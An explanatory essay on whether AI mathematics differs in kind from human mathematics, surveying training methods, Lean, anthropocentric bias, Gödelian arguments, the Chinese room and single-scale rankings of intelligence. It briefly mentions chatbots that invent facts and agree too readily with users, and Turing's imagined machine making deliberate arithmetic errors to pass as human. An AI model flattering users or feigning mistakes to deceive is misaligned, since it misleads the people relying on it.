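# Is machine mathematics different in kind from human mathematics? The evidence, and how comparing AI with people distorts judgement

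## What "different in kind" could mean

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do research mathematics. They write proofs and settle questions that specialists had left open, sometimes with close guidance from a mathematician and sometimes with very little help. Some people think models belong on the same scale of ability as schoolchildren, doctoral students and Fields medallists, and that the only question is how high they rank. Others think models reach the same theorems by doing something different from human mathematics.

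Results alone do not settle the question, because AI has succeeded at a very hard problem and still makes mistakes on easy ones. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step by computer the next day. Four days after the announcement, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which has 544 elementary prompts such as "count the blocks". *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached only 92.4 percent when the scoring required a right answer every time. This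 combination is odd, even though everyone miscounts sometimes. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the Zurich mathematician Johannes Schmitt remarks that virtually nobody with mathematical training would make so many basic errors and also come up with subtle, original and correct ideas.

### How a language model comes to do mathematics

A language model is a neural network that developers train to continue text. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion. In training, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes it, the network receives a passage with the last word missing and returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low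 one. A separate program compares the output with the missing word, works out which weights contributed to the error, and shifts them a little. This process repeats across an enormous body of text.

The units are tokens, chunks of text that are not always whole words. "Strawberry", for example, may reach the network as "straw" and "berry". *Can AI really do maths, or is it just guessing cleverly?* (Li, 2026) explains that models have miscounted the r's in "strawberry" because the network does not receive the separate letters.

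A network with only this training imitates text, including wrong solutions. To make it a problem solver, developers train it further on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out an attempt, the program compares the final answer with the correct one, and the training makes successful attempts more probable and failed ones less so. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe this as reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which usually comes on top of training on selected examples of worked reasoning. The resulting model writes a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A network has a fixed number of layers to compute with for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more steps, and the same model can fail a problem when limited to a few tokens but solve it when allowed more.

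Training a model to imitate human text should push it towards human methods, but rewarding it for correct answers allows any method that produces them.

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the one mathematicians use most in this work. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and the results already in the system. Even a step that any mathematician would accept as obvious needs a justification. Hartnett stresses in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that this checking lets people split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together with confidence. Lean cannot establish that the formal statement at the top of the file is the theorem people had in mind, so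 experts have to read that statement themselves.

### Lesser, or different

Suppose someone sorts a thousand mathematical problems from the easiest for people to the hardest. A merely weaker mathematician, such as a second-year student compared with a professor, solves them up to some point and fails beyond it, and improvement moves that point upward. This picture rests on the single-scale view, which assumes that every mind has a place on one line from less to more intelligent. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this the linear model of intelligence in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026).

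"Different" is a looser word, and people use it for at least four things.

People and machines may have different profiles, meaning that the order of tasks from easiest to hardest is different for each. An adult who learned English from law textbooks may read a contract with ease and get lost in a nursery rhyme, while a six-year-old native speaker has the opposite experience, so neither is simply better at English.

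Machine and human mathematics may differ in method, reaching the same answers by different internal steps. For example, two people can both add 17 and 28 to get 45, one by adding in columns and carrying the one, the other by adding 20 to 28 and subtracting 3.

A difference of product is a difference in the structure, length or readability of the finished proofs. Two correct proofs can differ like two sets of directions to the same station, where one is "follow the river to the bridge" and the other is a list of sixty turns. The list would get a stranger there, but few people could remember it or adapt it if a road were closed.

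The strongest claim is of a difference of principle, which means that one party has something, such as understanding, that the other could not have however much it improved. Similarly, making a photograph of a meal sharper will never make it edible.

A pocket calculator and a careful clerk produce the same sums by different steps. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar distinction between "outwardly" familiar intelligence, which acts as people do, and "inwardly" familiar intelligence, which does so by the same mechanisms. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, tests only for the outward kind.

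The fashionable word "alien" combines several of these senses. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence and comes from a fundamentally different process. The first claim is about profile and the second is about origin. A different origin is a reason to expect a different method, but it doesn't prove there is one, since two people can learn the same chess opening, one from a book and the other from a grandfather.

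In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish between unfamiliar abilities, unfamiliar goals, and ideas that people were unlikely to reach but can follow once they see them. They add a further possibility, that models use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. That would be a difference of principle in which people, rather than machines, lack something. They argue formally that an idealised network has more possible internal properties than finite descriptions can pick out. This shows only that such concepts could exist, and they say that whether trained models contain any is an empirical question.

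### What would count as evidence

Each sense needs its own kind of observation.

| Difference of | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Whole types of task that people find easy stay hard for models that solve much harder ones, across rewordings and new versions | Models and people fail in roughly the same order, or the mismatches vanish when models get more room to work |
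| Method | Researchers find steps inside a model that people do not use, and altering those steps changes the answers as predicted | The internal steps match a human procedure, typical errors included |
| Product | Experts who do not know the author can reliably pick out the machine's proofs | Experts cannot tell, or the differences disappear once both proofs are in the same format |
| Principle | An argument names what machines lack and shows why no improvement could supply it | A machine does what the argument ruled out |

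Wrong answers can reveal more about method than right ones. The shopper who forgets to carry gets 35, and the one who forgets to take away the 3 gets 48. But people use both methods, so for a model's method to be different in kind, it must fall outside the range of methods people use, not just differ from the one schools teach.

When comparing products, it is easy to mistake a difference in format for a difference in kind. Alpöge released a Lean file of 17 million lines and no conventional paper, but any Lean proof looks unlike a journal article, whoever wrote it, so it is fairer to compare Lean with Lean, or prose with prose. Surprise is also weak evidence of a difference in kind. A 2026 news report in Nature describes how Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve one of Paul Erdős's problems with a strategy that surprised specialists, but good human proofs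 surprise specialists too.

Claims of principle are the hardest to test, and some are untestable as phrased. Millière and Rathkopf point out that if the definition of an ability includes its physical basis, then silicon machines lack the ability by definition, and no experiment can show otherwise. A claim of principle counts as evidence only if it implies that a machine will fail to do something, or at least gives a reason that does not depend on the definition.

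### Two opposite errors

Judging any of this requires the distinction between performance and competence, which psychologists and linguists have used since the 1960s. Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, and competence is the underlying ability. Other factors may hide competence or make up for its absence. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who does well by cheating and a student who knows the material but fails out of anxiety.

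Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, abilities or motives to something without enough evidence for them. Anthropocentric bias is the reverse mistake of denying that a system has an ability because the system doesn't show or exercise it as humans do. Millière and Rathkopf find two forms of this bias. One is to treat every failure as proof that the ability is missing. They illustrate it with letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", on which models had matched or beaten the average person. Scores dropped when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and some of them concluded that models had no general grasp of analogy. Others replied that poor counting may have hidden a sound grasp of analogy, because the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a programming tool.

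The other form, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, is to accept that a system succeeded but dismiss the success because its steps were not human ones. They propose asking how general the method is. A procedure that works for new numbers counts as competence at addition, however strange it looks, while a giant table of memorised sums does not.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses anthropocentric bias alongside a related error, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses another, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". This is measuring other minds against an inflated view of human ability, for instance by excusing people's mistakes but counting every mistake a machine makes.

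One person can easily make both errors. A reader sees a model's elegant proof and assumes that the model must be as good with numbers as a mathematician, and so can surely count. The next day the same model miscounts the letters in a word, and the reader decides that the proof was luck or copying. Both judgements assume that abilities which occur together in people also occur together in machines.

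### Deficit and difference in psychology

Psychologists debated a similar question about people half a century ago. Many attributed the low test scores of poor and minority children in the United States to weaker language and reasoning, supposedly caused by the children's surroundings. Michael Cole and Jerome Bruner argued in *Cultural Differences and Inferences about Psychological Processes* (1971) that the scores showed a difference in the situations where people use their abilities, not that the abilities were missing.

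Part of their evidence came from the linguist William Labov. In a standard interview, an eight-year-old Black boy gave answers of a word or so and looked like a case of verbal deprivation. The same interviewer came back with one of the boy's friends and some potato chips. He lay down on the floor and brought up taboo subjects in dialect, and the boy talked eagerly. Cole's own work in Liberia gave similar results. Kpelle rice farmers who heard a list of 20 words recalled about 9 to 11 of them. They hardly improved over repeated trials, and incentives made little difference. Their recall improved greatly when the researchers put the same items into folk stories. Farmers who could not read were also better than Yale students at estimating how many cups of rice a bowl held.

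Cole and Bruner concluded that "negative evidence is mute" about underlying capacity. They also wrote that a conclusion of equal competence is often equally unwarranted, and that poor performance still matters if it occurs in situations people have to deal with in life. By 1975 Cole was uneasy with the whole dispute. In *Theorizing about Socialization of Cognition*, Cole and Scribner (1975) describe a field in which some writers denied "higher order" skills to whole societies and others held that every apparent difference hid a universal sameness.

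For studying machines, the useful part of this is the advice to vary the situation before concluding that an ability is absent. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case that closely parallels the folk stories. In one study, people outperformed language models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The farmers and students in the rice-bowl example had different strengths despite belonging to one species, so a mismatch between what models and people find easy does not by itself amount to a difference in kind.

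The analogy fails at its starting assumptions. Cole and Bruner could rely on a strong presumption that human groups share the same basic mental capacities, and on the linguists' argument that anyone who speaks a language must have the considerable capacity that speaking requires. No such presumption covers a neural network, and the two sides dispute whether a network's fluent language implies the capacities that underlie fluent language in people.

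Success is also weaker evidence of ability in a machine than in a person. Cole and Bruner note that a single correct use of a grammatical form could be enough to credit a speaker with knowing the rule. But a model's training data may have included the answer. According to The Yale Review, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on one programming test's questions from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

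The hidden causes of failure differ too. Labov's explanation was that children in such interviews had good reason to be guarded. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, worked better after prompts such as "You can do this", though he said nobody knew why. This is not evidence that the system had been nervous, because encouraging words may simply resemble the text that precedes good work in the training data.

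Researchers can test a model in ways that Labov could not test children. They can run it on the same question a hundred times from the same starting state, or alter one part of its internal calculation to see which answers change.

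## Philosophical arguments that machines could never do mathematics as people do

Some philosophers have tried to show by argument alone that machines differ in principle from human mathematicians. The best-known argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Philosophers have also argued that a machine cannot really follow a rule, or that it cannot understand the symbols it handles.

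### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of axioms to start from, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The rules refer only to the shapes of the symbols, so a clerk who didn't know what they meant could check a derivation. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, including 0 = 1.

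Gödel turned statements about a system's proofs into statements about whole numbers by giving every formula and proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Checking a proof is mechanical, so it becomes a calculation with code numbers, which arithmetic can express.

This let him build a sentence that refers to itself. Some formulas have a blank where a number can go, such as "__ is even". Another is "filling the blank in the formula with code number __ with that same number gives a sentence that has no proof". This formula has a code number too, say n. Putting n in its blank gives a sentence, which logicians call G. G states that the sentence made by putting n in the blank of formula n has no proof. That sentence is G itself, so G is true exactly when the system has no proof of G.

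Suppose the system proved G. It could then check the proof by calculation, so it would also prove that G has a proof. That is the negation of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

All of this assumes that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The system can carry out the reasoning in the last paragraph, so it proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent system cannot do.

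### From the theorem to the mind

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, the Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961) used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine could be an adequate model of the mind. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. Someone could write these down as the axioms and rules of a formal system that proves exactly what the machine can produce as true. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it cannot produce as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that for every such machine there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.

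An engineer could add G to the machine as a new axiom, but this makes a new machine with a new unprovable sentence. The engineer could also build in Gödel's procedure, so that the machine adds such sentences endlessly. Lucas replied that the endless list must come from some finite rule, and that Gödel's procedure applies to the machine that contains that rule.

Turing had already answered a similar argument in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He accepted that every particular machine has limits, but noted that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has none. He added that a person who outwits one machine has beaten only that machine, and another might be cleverer. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better. He imagined a game in which an opponent names one machine as a model of the mind and Lucas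 then finds something it cannot do. He agreed that machines would outdo people in many ways and that the questions that defeat them are rather trivial. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore not refute his argument.

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not find truths by any algorithm that they could know to be sound (to yield only truths). He inferred that their insight is not computation, and looked to undiscovered physics in the brain to explain it.

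### The missing premise

Gödel's reasoning lets a person prove that if the system is consistent, then G is true, but the machine can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument, by Ernest Nagel and James Newman.

Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but Lucas would have to know much more. The system he must know to be consistent is supposed to match his own mind, so it covers all the mathematics he could ever prove.

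*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) shows how hard it can be to know whether a formal system is consistent. Its example adds the Riemann hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. Georg Kreisel had shown that the hypothesis can be stated in a form in which, if it is false, a calculation will eventually find a counterexample. Peano arithmetic could then refute the hypothesis, so the enlarged system would be inconsistent. If the hypothesis is true, the enlarged system is consistent. Nobody could therefore know that this system was consistent without knowing that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and in 2018 nobody knew that. People know it now, but from a proof produced with an AI model, not from inspecting the system for contradictions. Koellner meant the example only as an illustration. A mind that could tell, for every system, whether it was consistent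 would already have a power that no machine has, so anyone who assumes such a mind is assuming what the argument is supposed to prove.

Lucas was aware of this difficulty, as Putnam had suggested to him that people are inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas replied that people are fallible, which is different from being inconsistent. An inconsistent system can prove any statement, while people who discover a contradiction in their beliefs give up at least one of them. He also thought a mind could reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, since thought would otherwise be impossible.

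Resolving to remove contradictions isn't enough, because a person can do that without knowing whether there are any. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory, which was close to common sense, turned out to be inconsistent. Machines can also give informal grounds, since a language model can write a page of prose on why Peano arithmetic is surely consistent. Lucas could reply that a full description of the model must include its prose, and that Gödel's method applies to everything in that description. But then someone has to know that everything the model asserts is consistent, and a model that counts the same blocks differently on two occasions is inconsistent.

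*Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas in the same journal, called his argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". A well-known retort applies the same reasoning to a person, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself if he asserted it. Everyone else can see that it is true, but nobody concludes from this that other people have a mental power he lacks.

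Penrose's 1994 book contains a further argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found more interesting than the familiar one. It concerns a mathematician who is sure that her own methods are sound, and no one has to inspect a system and find it consistent. She supposes, for the sake of argument, that her methods amount to some system F. F is then sound, and so is F together with the statement "my methods amount to F". She can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system should be able to prove everything she can work out from the supposition, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so she concludes that her methods do not amount to F, whatever F is.

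Chalmers replied that the fault lies in her certainty that her own methods are sound, which leads to a contradiction whether or not she is a machine. The logician Feferman, in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*, called the book a "bravura performance" but did not accept its case against machines. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, formalized the argument in a system with the notions of truth and provability it requires, and proved it invalid there.

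### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew a weaker conclusion about an idealised human mind, one with unlimited time and memory that makes no mistakes. Either no machine can match this mind, or there are mathematical problems that people could never solve by any proof, and both may be true. Suppose a machine produces exactly the mathematics this mind could prove. By Gödel's theorem, a machine that produces only mathematical truths cannot produce all of them, so some truths would be beyond both the machine and the mind.

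Gödel called this a "mathematically established fact", and Koellner supports him by showing that it follows from explicit assumptions. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and can solve every problem, but he knew that he had not proved it. He allowed that the mind might instead be a machine that cannot fully understand its own workings, and that people might mistake this inability for a lack of limits.

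Koellner's analysis shows that the theorem prevents the idealised mind from knowing, of any particular machine, that the two are equivalent. But William Reinhardt proved that the same assumptions allow the mind to be equivalent to some machine, and Timothy Carlson proved that they even allow the mind to know this, though not to know which machine it is. Paul Benacerraf had raised this possibility in 1967. In the same way, a person can know that some raffle ticket will win without knowing which one. Lucas and Penrose concluded that the mind is not a machine, but their argument shows only that the mind cannot know which machine it is, if it is one.

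The assumptions favour Lucas and Penrose. Under them, the idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, including truths that have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants this because it makes his negative result stronger, but he doubts that the idealisation makes sense. It certainly doesn't describe human mathematicians, who, like actual computers, run out of time long before Gödel's limits matter to them. The either-or conclusion has no bearing on whether people or computers get further in practice.

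### Following a rule

A pocket calculator and a child who has learned to add both give 12 for 7 + 5. Some readers of Ludwig Wittgenstein hold that only the child follows the rule of addition, while the calculator merely conforms to it.

The argument starts from a puzzle about rules. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes Wittgenstein's version, that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since any course of action fits the rule on some interpretation. Saul Kripke gave the standard illustration in 1982. In it, someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Her past answers all fit addition, but they fit equally well a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The puzzle is what makes it true that she meant addition all along, so that 125 is the right answer to 68 + 57 and 5 is a mistake.

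The mechanism of a person's brain or a calculator's wiring explains why an answer came out, but not what makes the answer correct. Wittgenstein explored this problem with the example of a pianola, a piano that plays from a punched paper roll. As Raleigh explains in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, the holes in the roll can't simply mean whatever they cause the piano to play, because a broken pianola produces hisses and bangs, and the holes do not mean those. Saying that the holes mean the notes a pianola in good condition would play takes for granted which notes are the right ones.

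Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a language model can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which people can challenge each other's answers and hold each other to them. On this view, following a rule depends on one's position in the practice, just as marking a ballot counts as voting only if the person is registered. Fenoglio accepts that no behaviour could therefore show that a machine follows rules, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the position they lack.

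As an argument about mathematics, this has a serious weakness, because Kripke's puzzle applies to people as much as to machines. A person's brain and past answers determine what counts as correct no better than a network's weights do. On Fenoglio's account, people differ from machines in belonging to a community. That is a difference in status, and it gives no reason to think that the child and the machine calculate differently. Raleigh makes the related point that the puzzle shows only that the mechanical picture of the mind leaves the question of correctness unanswered, not that the picture is false.

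In a weaker sense, "following a rule" might only require giving the rule as a reason, noticing departures from it and correcting them. Behaviour would then count as evidence, and language models do some of this, though the reasons they give may not match how they calculated. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes trained agents that came to use one symbol consistently for their own state, although nobody had stated such a rule. It concludes that whether they follow the rule or only accord with it depends on one's philosophical commitments, and that the facts about the agents are the same either way.

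The contrast between people who follow rules and machines that do not also has an odd history, because Turing arrived at his abstract machine by analysing what a human clerk does with a pencil, paper and fixed instructions. Wittgenstein himself said that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate" (Lupacchini, 2026, *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*).

### The Chinese room

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher John Searle wanted to show conclusively that digital computers can never understand language or think. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he considered a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story about a customer who stormed out of a restaurant because his hamburger was burnt, the program could answer that he had not eaten it.

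Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. He does not know that one batch is a story, another is a list of questions, and the symbols he hands back are answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

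The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, which also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. The system would then be only a part of him, so he argues that it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

That last step is weak, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a cold house contains a hot oven. Searle also answers that the part of him which handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part which handles Chinese knows only which squiggle comes after which. But this is what his opponents dispute. He accuses them, fairly enough, of assuming that the system understands because it gives the right answers, but neither side has an independent test of understanding.

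Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine that does. But he holds that thinking requires causal powers equal to the brain's and that no program supplies them by itself. He does not describe these powers in enough detail for anyone to check whether a given computer has them.

The room in Searle's argument could produce mathematics in addition to answers about restaurants. A formal proof can be checked by the shapes of its symbols alone, so a man with the right rulebook could hand out a correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without knowing what a number is. Mathematicians outside could read the proof and learn from it. Whether a proof must be intelligible to people is a separate question. Searle's argument concerns only whether anything in the room understands what the proof is about.

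### Turing's answer

Turing thought his own test was unfair to machines in one respect. If a man had to pretend to be a machine, his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would infer that he could not think. Likewise, a machine might fail the test because it does something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this a very strong objection, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well. Passing the test is then good evidence of thinking, though failing it proves little. On this view, machines and people could think by very different methods without differing in principle.

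In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds, the answer comes back as 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine playing the imitation game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

Language models make such mistakes without anyone planning them. Turing helps to explain how a computer can do this by distinguishing errors of functioning, which are faults in the equipment, from errors of conclusion, which are false statements made by equipment that works as designed. When a model miscounts the blocks in a picture, the chip may have done every multiplication correctly. Turing expected learning machines to make errors of conclusion, and he proposed to build such a machine by teaching a simple "child machine".

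This also weakens Lucas's argument. A computer whose circuits follow exact rules can still assert falsehoods and contradict itself, as people do. Gödel's theorem applies to consistent systems, and a machine's assertions need not be consistent.

### Would machines fail to prove anything?

Gödel's theorem does set a limit, but it applies to machines and people alike. If the rules of Lean are consistent, no AI system or person working within those rules can prove that they are. The theorem doesn't prevent either from moving to a stronger system that can prove it, or from repeating the step. For example, the natural axioms for sets of whole numbers prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, the axioms at the next level prove that those axioms are consistent, and so on.

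Every consistent machine of Lucas's kind fails to prove some truth, but that truth may be different for each machine, just as everyone has a mother but no one is the mother of everyone. Any theorem that people have proved can be proved by some machine, because a trivial machine could print the written proof. An argument that machines will fail would have to concern what they can find in a reasonable time, which Gödel's theorem does not cover.

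Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complex artefact might one day have a mind and answer even the Gödel question correctly, but he would then have refused to call it a machine. His thesis is therefore about things whose behaviour follows from their parts and starting state, apart from some random choices. Whether humans are such things is a question about brains that logic cannot settle. Koellner's results also suggest this, since neither half of Gödel's either-or can be proved or refuted in the systems he examined.

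Neither Searle nor Fenoglio predicts that machines will fail at any piece of mathematics. Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect, and Fenoglio excludes behaviour as evidence. The recent successes of AI therefore do not count against their arguments, which also don't help predict what AI will do next. Searle's conclusion is that a machine can prove a theorem without anything in it understanding the theorem, and Fenoglio's is that only people can vouch for the result. Someone could accept both and still expect machines to prove every theorem that people prove.

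## Arguments against ranking AI and people on one scale

People who ask whether AI has reached "human level", or when it will overtake people, assume that one scale can measure both. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject this assumption. They describe the usual scale as a ladder. Narrow AI, such as the chess program Deep Blue, is at the bottom and does only one kind of task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is next, and many writers define it as AI at least as capable as people at most mental tasks. Superintelligence is at the top and far exceeds people in practically everything. Forecasts of exponential growth also depend on this scale, because they plot intelligence over time as a single number.

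### What is wrong with "human level"

Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain that the standard shifts. People regarded chess mastery as a pinnacle of intellect until machines achieved it, and then decided it was not enough.

The standard is also vague, since people and machines are good at different things and somebody has to decide how much each thing matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a language model scores 95 out of 100 on proofs and 60 on counting, while an ordinary adult scores 10 on proofs and 99 on counting. With equal weights, the model averages 77.5 and the adult 54.5. If counting makes up four fifths of the mark, the model gets 67 and the adult about 81. Both weightings are defensible, the second because most people need to count far more often than they need to prove anything, but they give opposite rankings. A comparison across thousands of tasks allows many more weightings.

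Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that using humans as the standard is arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at spelling, but nobody uses them as the benchmark. People learn to speak easily, but they reason poorly about abstract propositions and hold very little in working memory. A test built around human strengths gives these weaknesses little weight.

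These objections would matter little if a single quantity determined performance on every task, as temperature determines the readings of different thermometers. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who held that people have a set of specific aptitudes rather than one all-purpose mechanism. They also ask why picking out objects in a cluttered room should belong to the same ability as solving verbal puzzles. Language models already beat the human average on IQ tests. A high score may go with other abilities in people, but that correlation within one species gives no reason to expect those abilities in a model. Philosophical argument cannot settle whether scores on different tests do rise and fall together, because that is a statistical question.

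The argument about weights applies only when each party is better at something. If the model in the example raised its counting score to 99.5, it would beat the adult under every weighting, so ranking it higher on those two tasks would not be arbitrary. For the same reason, nobody disputes that a professor is better at mathematics than a second-year student. Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, which hardly requires a common scale either. The objection is strongest against the term "human level", which implies that two very different sets of strengths can be equal overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as human and machine architectures differ, but this prediction could be wrong.

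### Savant systems

Their paper builds on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who noticed that chatbots fit nowhere on the ladder. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, points out that they combine information from many subjects and respond flexibly to new situations, as dogs and octopuses do, so they are not narrow. They can write a ten-page paper in seconds, which no person can, but they also invent facts and agree too readily with their users. She calls them "savant systems".

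Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine whose behaviour on mental tasks matches a normal human's. She doubts that anyone will build one by improving chatbots, because engineers would have to make the chatbots worse at what they do best. AI could therefore surpass people without ever resembling them, and she warns that people who wait for humanlike AI may be caught off guard.

Someone could accept all this and still argue that a machine could reach the human level of intelligence overall with a very unhuman mix of strengths, just as hikers who climb a mountain by different routes all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

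They also have reservations about the word "savant". It comes from "savant syndrome", a label for people with a cognitive or developmental disability and an extraordinary skill, such as naming the day of the week for any date. The label replaced "idiot savant", a stereotype often applied to autistic people, and a large part of the autistic community finds the concept deeply problematic. Many highly intelligent autistic people have no significant cognitive deficit, and some people called savants are not autistic. The scholar Joseph Straus recommends treating such skills as part of normal human variation. Calling a machine a savant also treats the typical human profile as normal and every departure from it as a gift or a defect.

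### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to call AI "strange intelligence", in contrast to the "familiar intelligence" of beings that think as we do. Strangeness in this sense depends on the observer. An octopus is stranger to people than a dog is, and people are presumably strange to octopuses. Calling AI strange therefore doesn't rank it above or below people.

One definition of intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. No finite being succeeds in all of them. For example, a language model achieves nothing on a server without power, and neither does a person at the bottom of the sea. Since there are countless possible goals and environments and no correct way to weight them, the definition gives no single score.

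They conclude that sceptics cannot use one bizarre failure, or failures on a small range of tasks, as proof that a system lacks general intelligence, and that enthusiasts cannot use one brilliant success as proof that it has a broadly human set of abilities. Their example of a bizarre failure is an image-recognition program that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle. People would never make this mistake, but they fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that people therefore lack general intelligence.

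The rule covers only general verdicts. If a model miscounts blocks, people who need blocks counted can still reasonably call that a deficiency. The rule also leaves open how many kinds of failure would add up to a general verdict, so a determined defender could set aside each new failure as an isolated case.

### Abilities that a test can miss

Millière and Rathkopf describe two errors in answering a narrower question, whether a system has a particular ability. They call the first "auxiliary oversight", which means treating every failure as a missing ability. But a student who cannot do a problem in her head may solve it at once with pen and paper.

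The obstacle can also be inside the system. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 7 = 4, because seven hours after nine o'clock it is four o'clock. Suppose that developers train a small network on half of the 144 sums of this kind and keep the other half for testing. The network can get the training sums right by memorising them or by developing a method that works for all 144. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which networks trained on this type of arithmetic did both. The general method formed while the memorised answers were still there, and those answers interfered with it on new sums. At that stage, a network might get a new sum such as 9 + 7 wrong even though it already had a method for solving it. A tester who saw only its answers would conclude that it had only memorised the training sums. Later in training, the memorised answers faded and the networks did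 well on new sums.

This is better evidence of a hidden ability than a teacher's remark that a pupil is cleverer than his marks suggest, because the researchers found the method by examining the network's internal calculations, and the later scores confirmed that it worked.

The second error, mechanistic chauvinism, would lead someone to dismiss a machine that adds correctly but never carries a digit. Suppose the machine represents each number by its remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7, so that 17 becomes (2, 2, 3) and 28 becomes (1, 3, 0). To add them, it adds each pair of remainders, divides the sums by 3, 5 and 7 respectively, and keeps the new remainders, (0, 0, 3). The only number below 105 with these remainders is 45, the right answer. The machine's mistakes would also be strange. If the last remainder were off by 1, the result would be (0, 0, 4), which is 60, whereas a person who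 forgot to carry would get 35.

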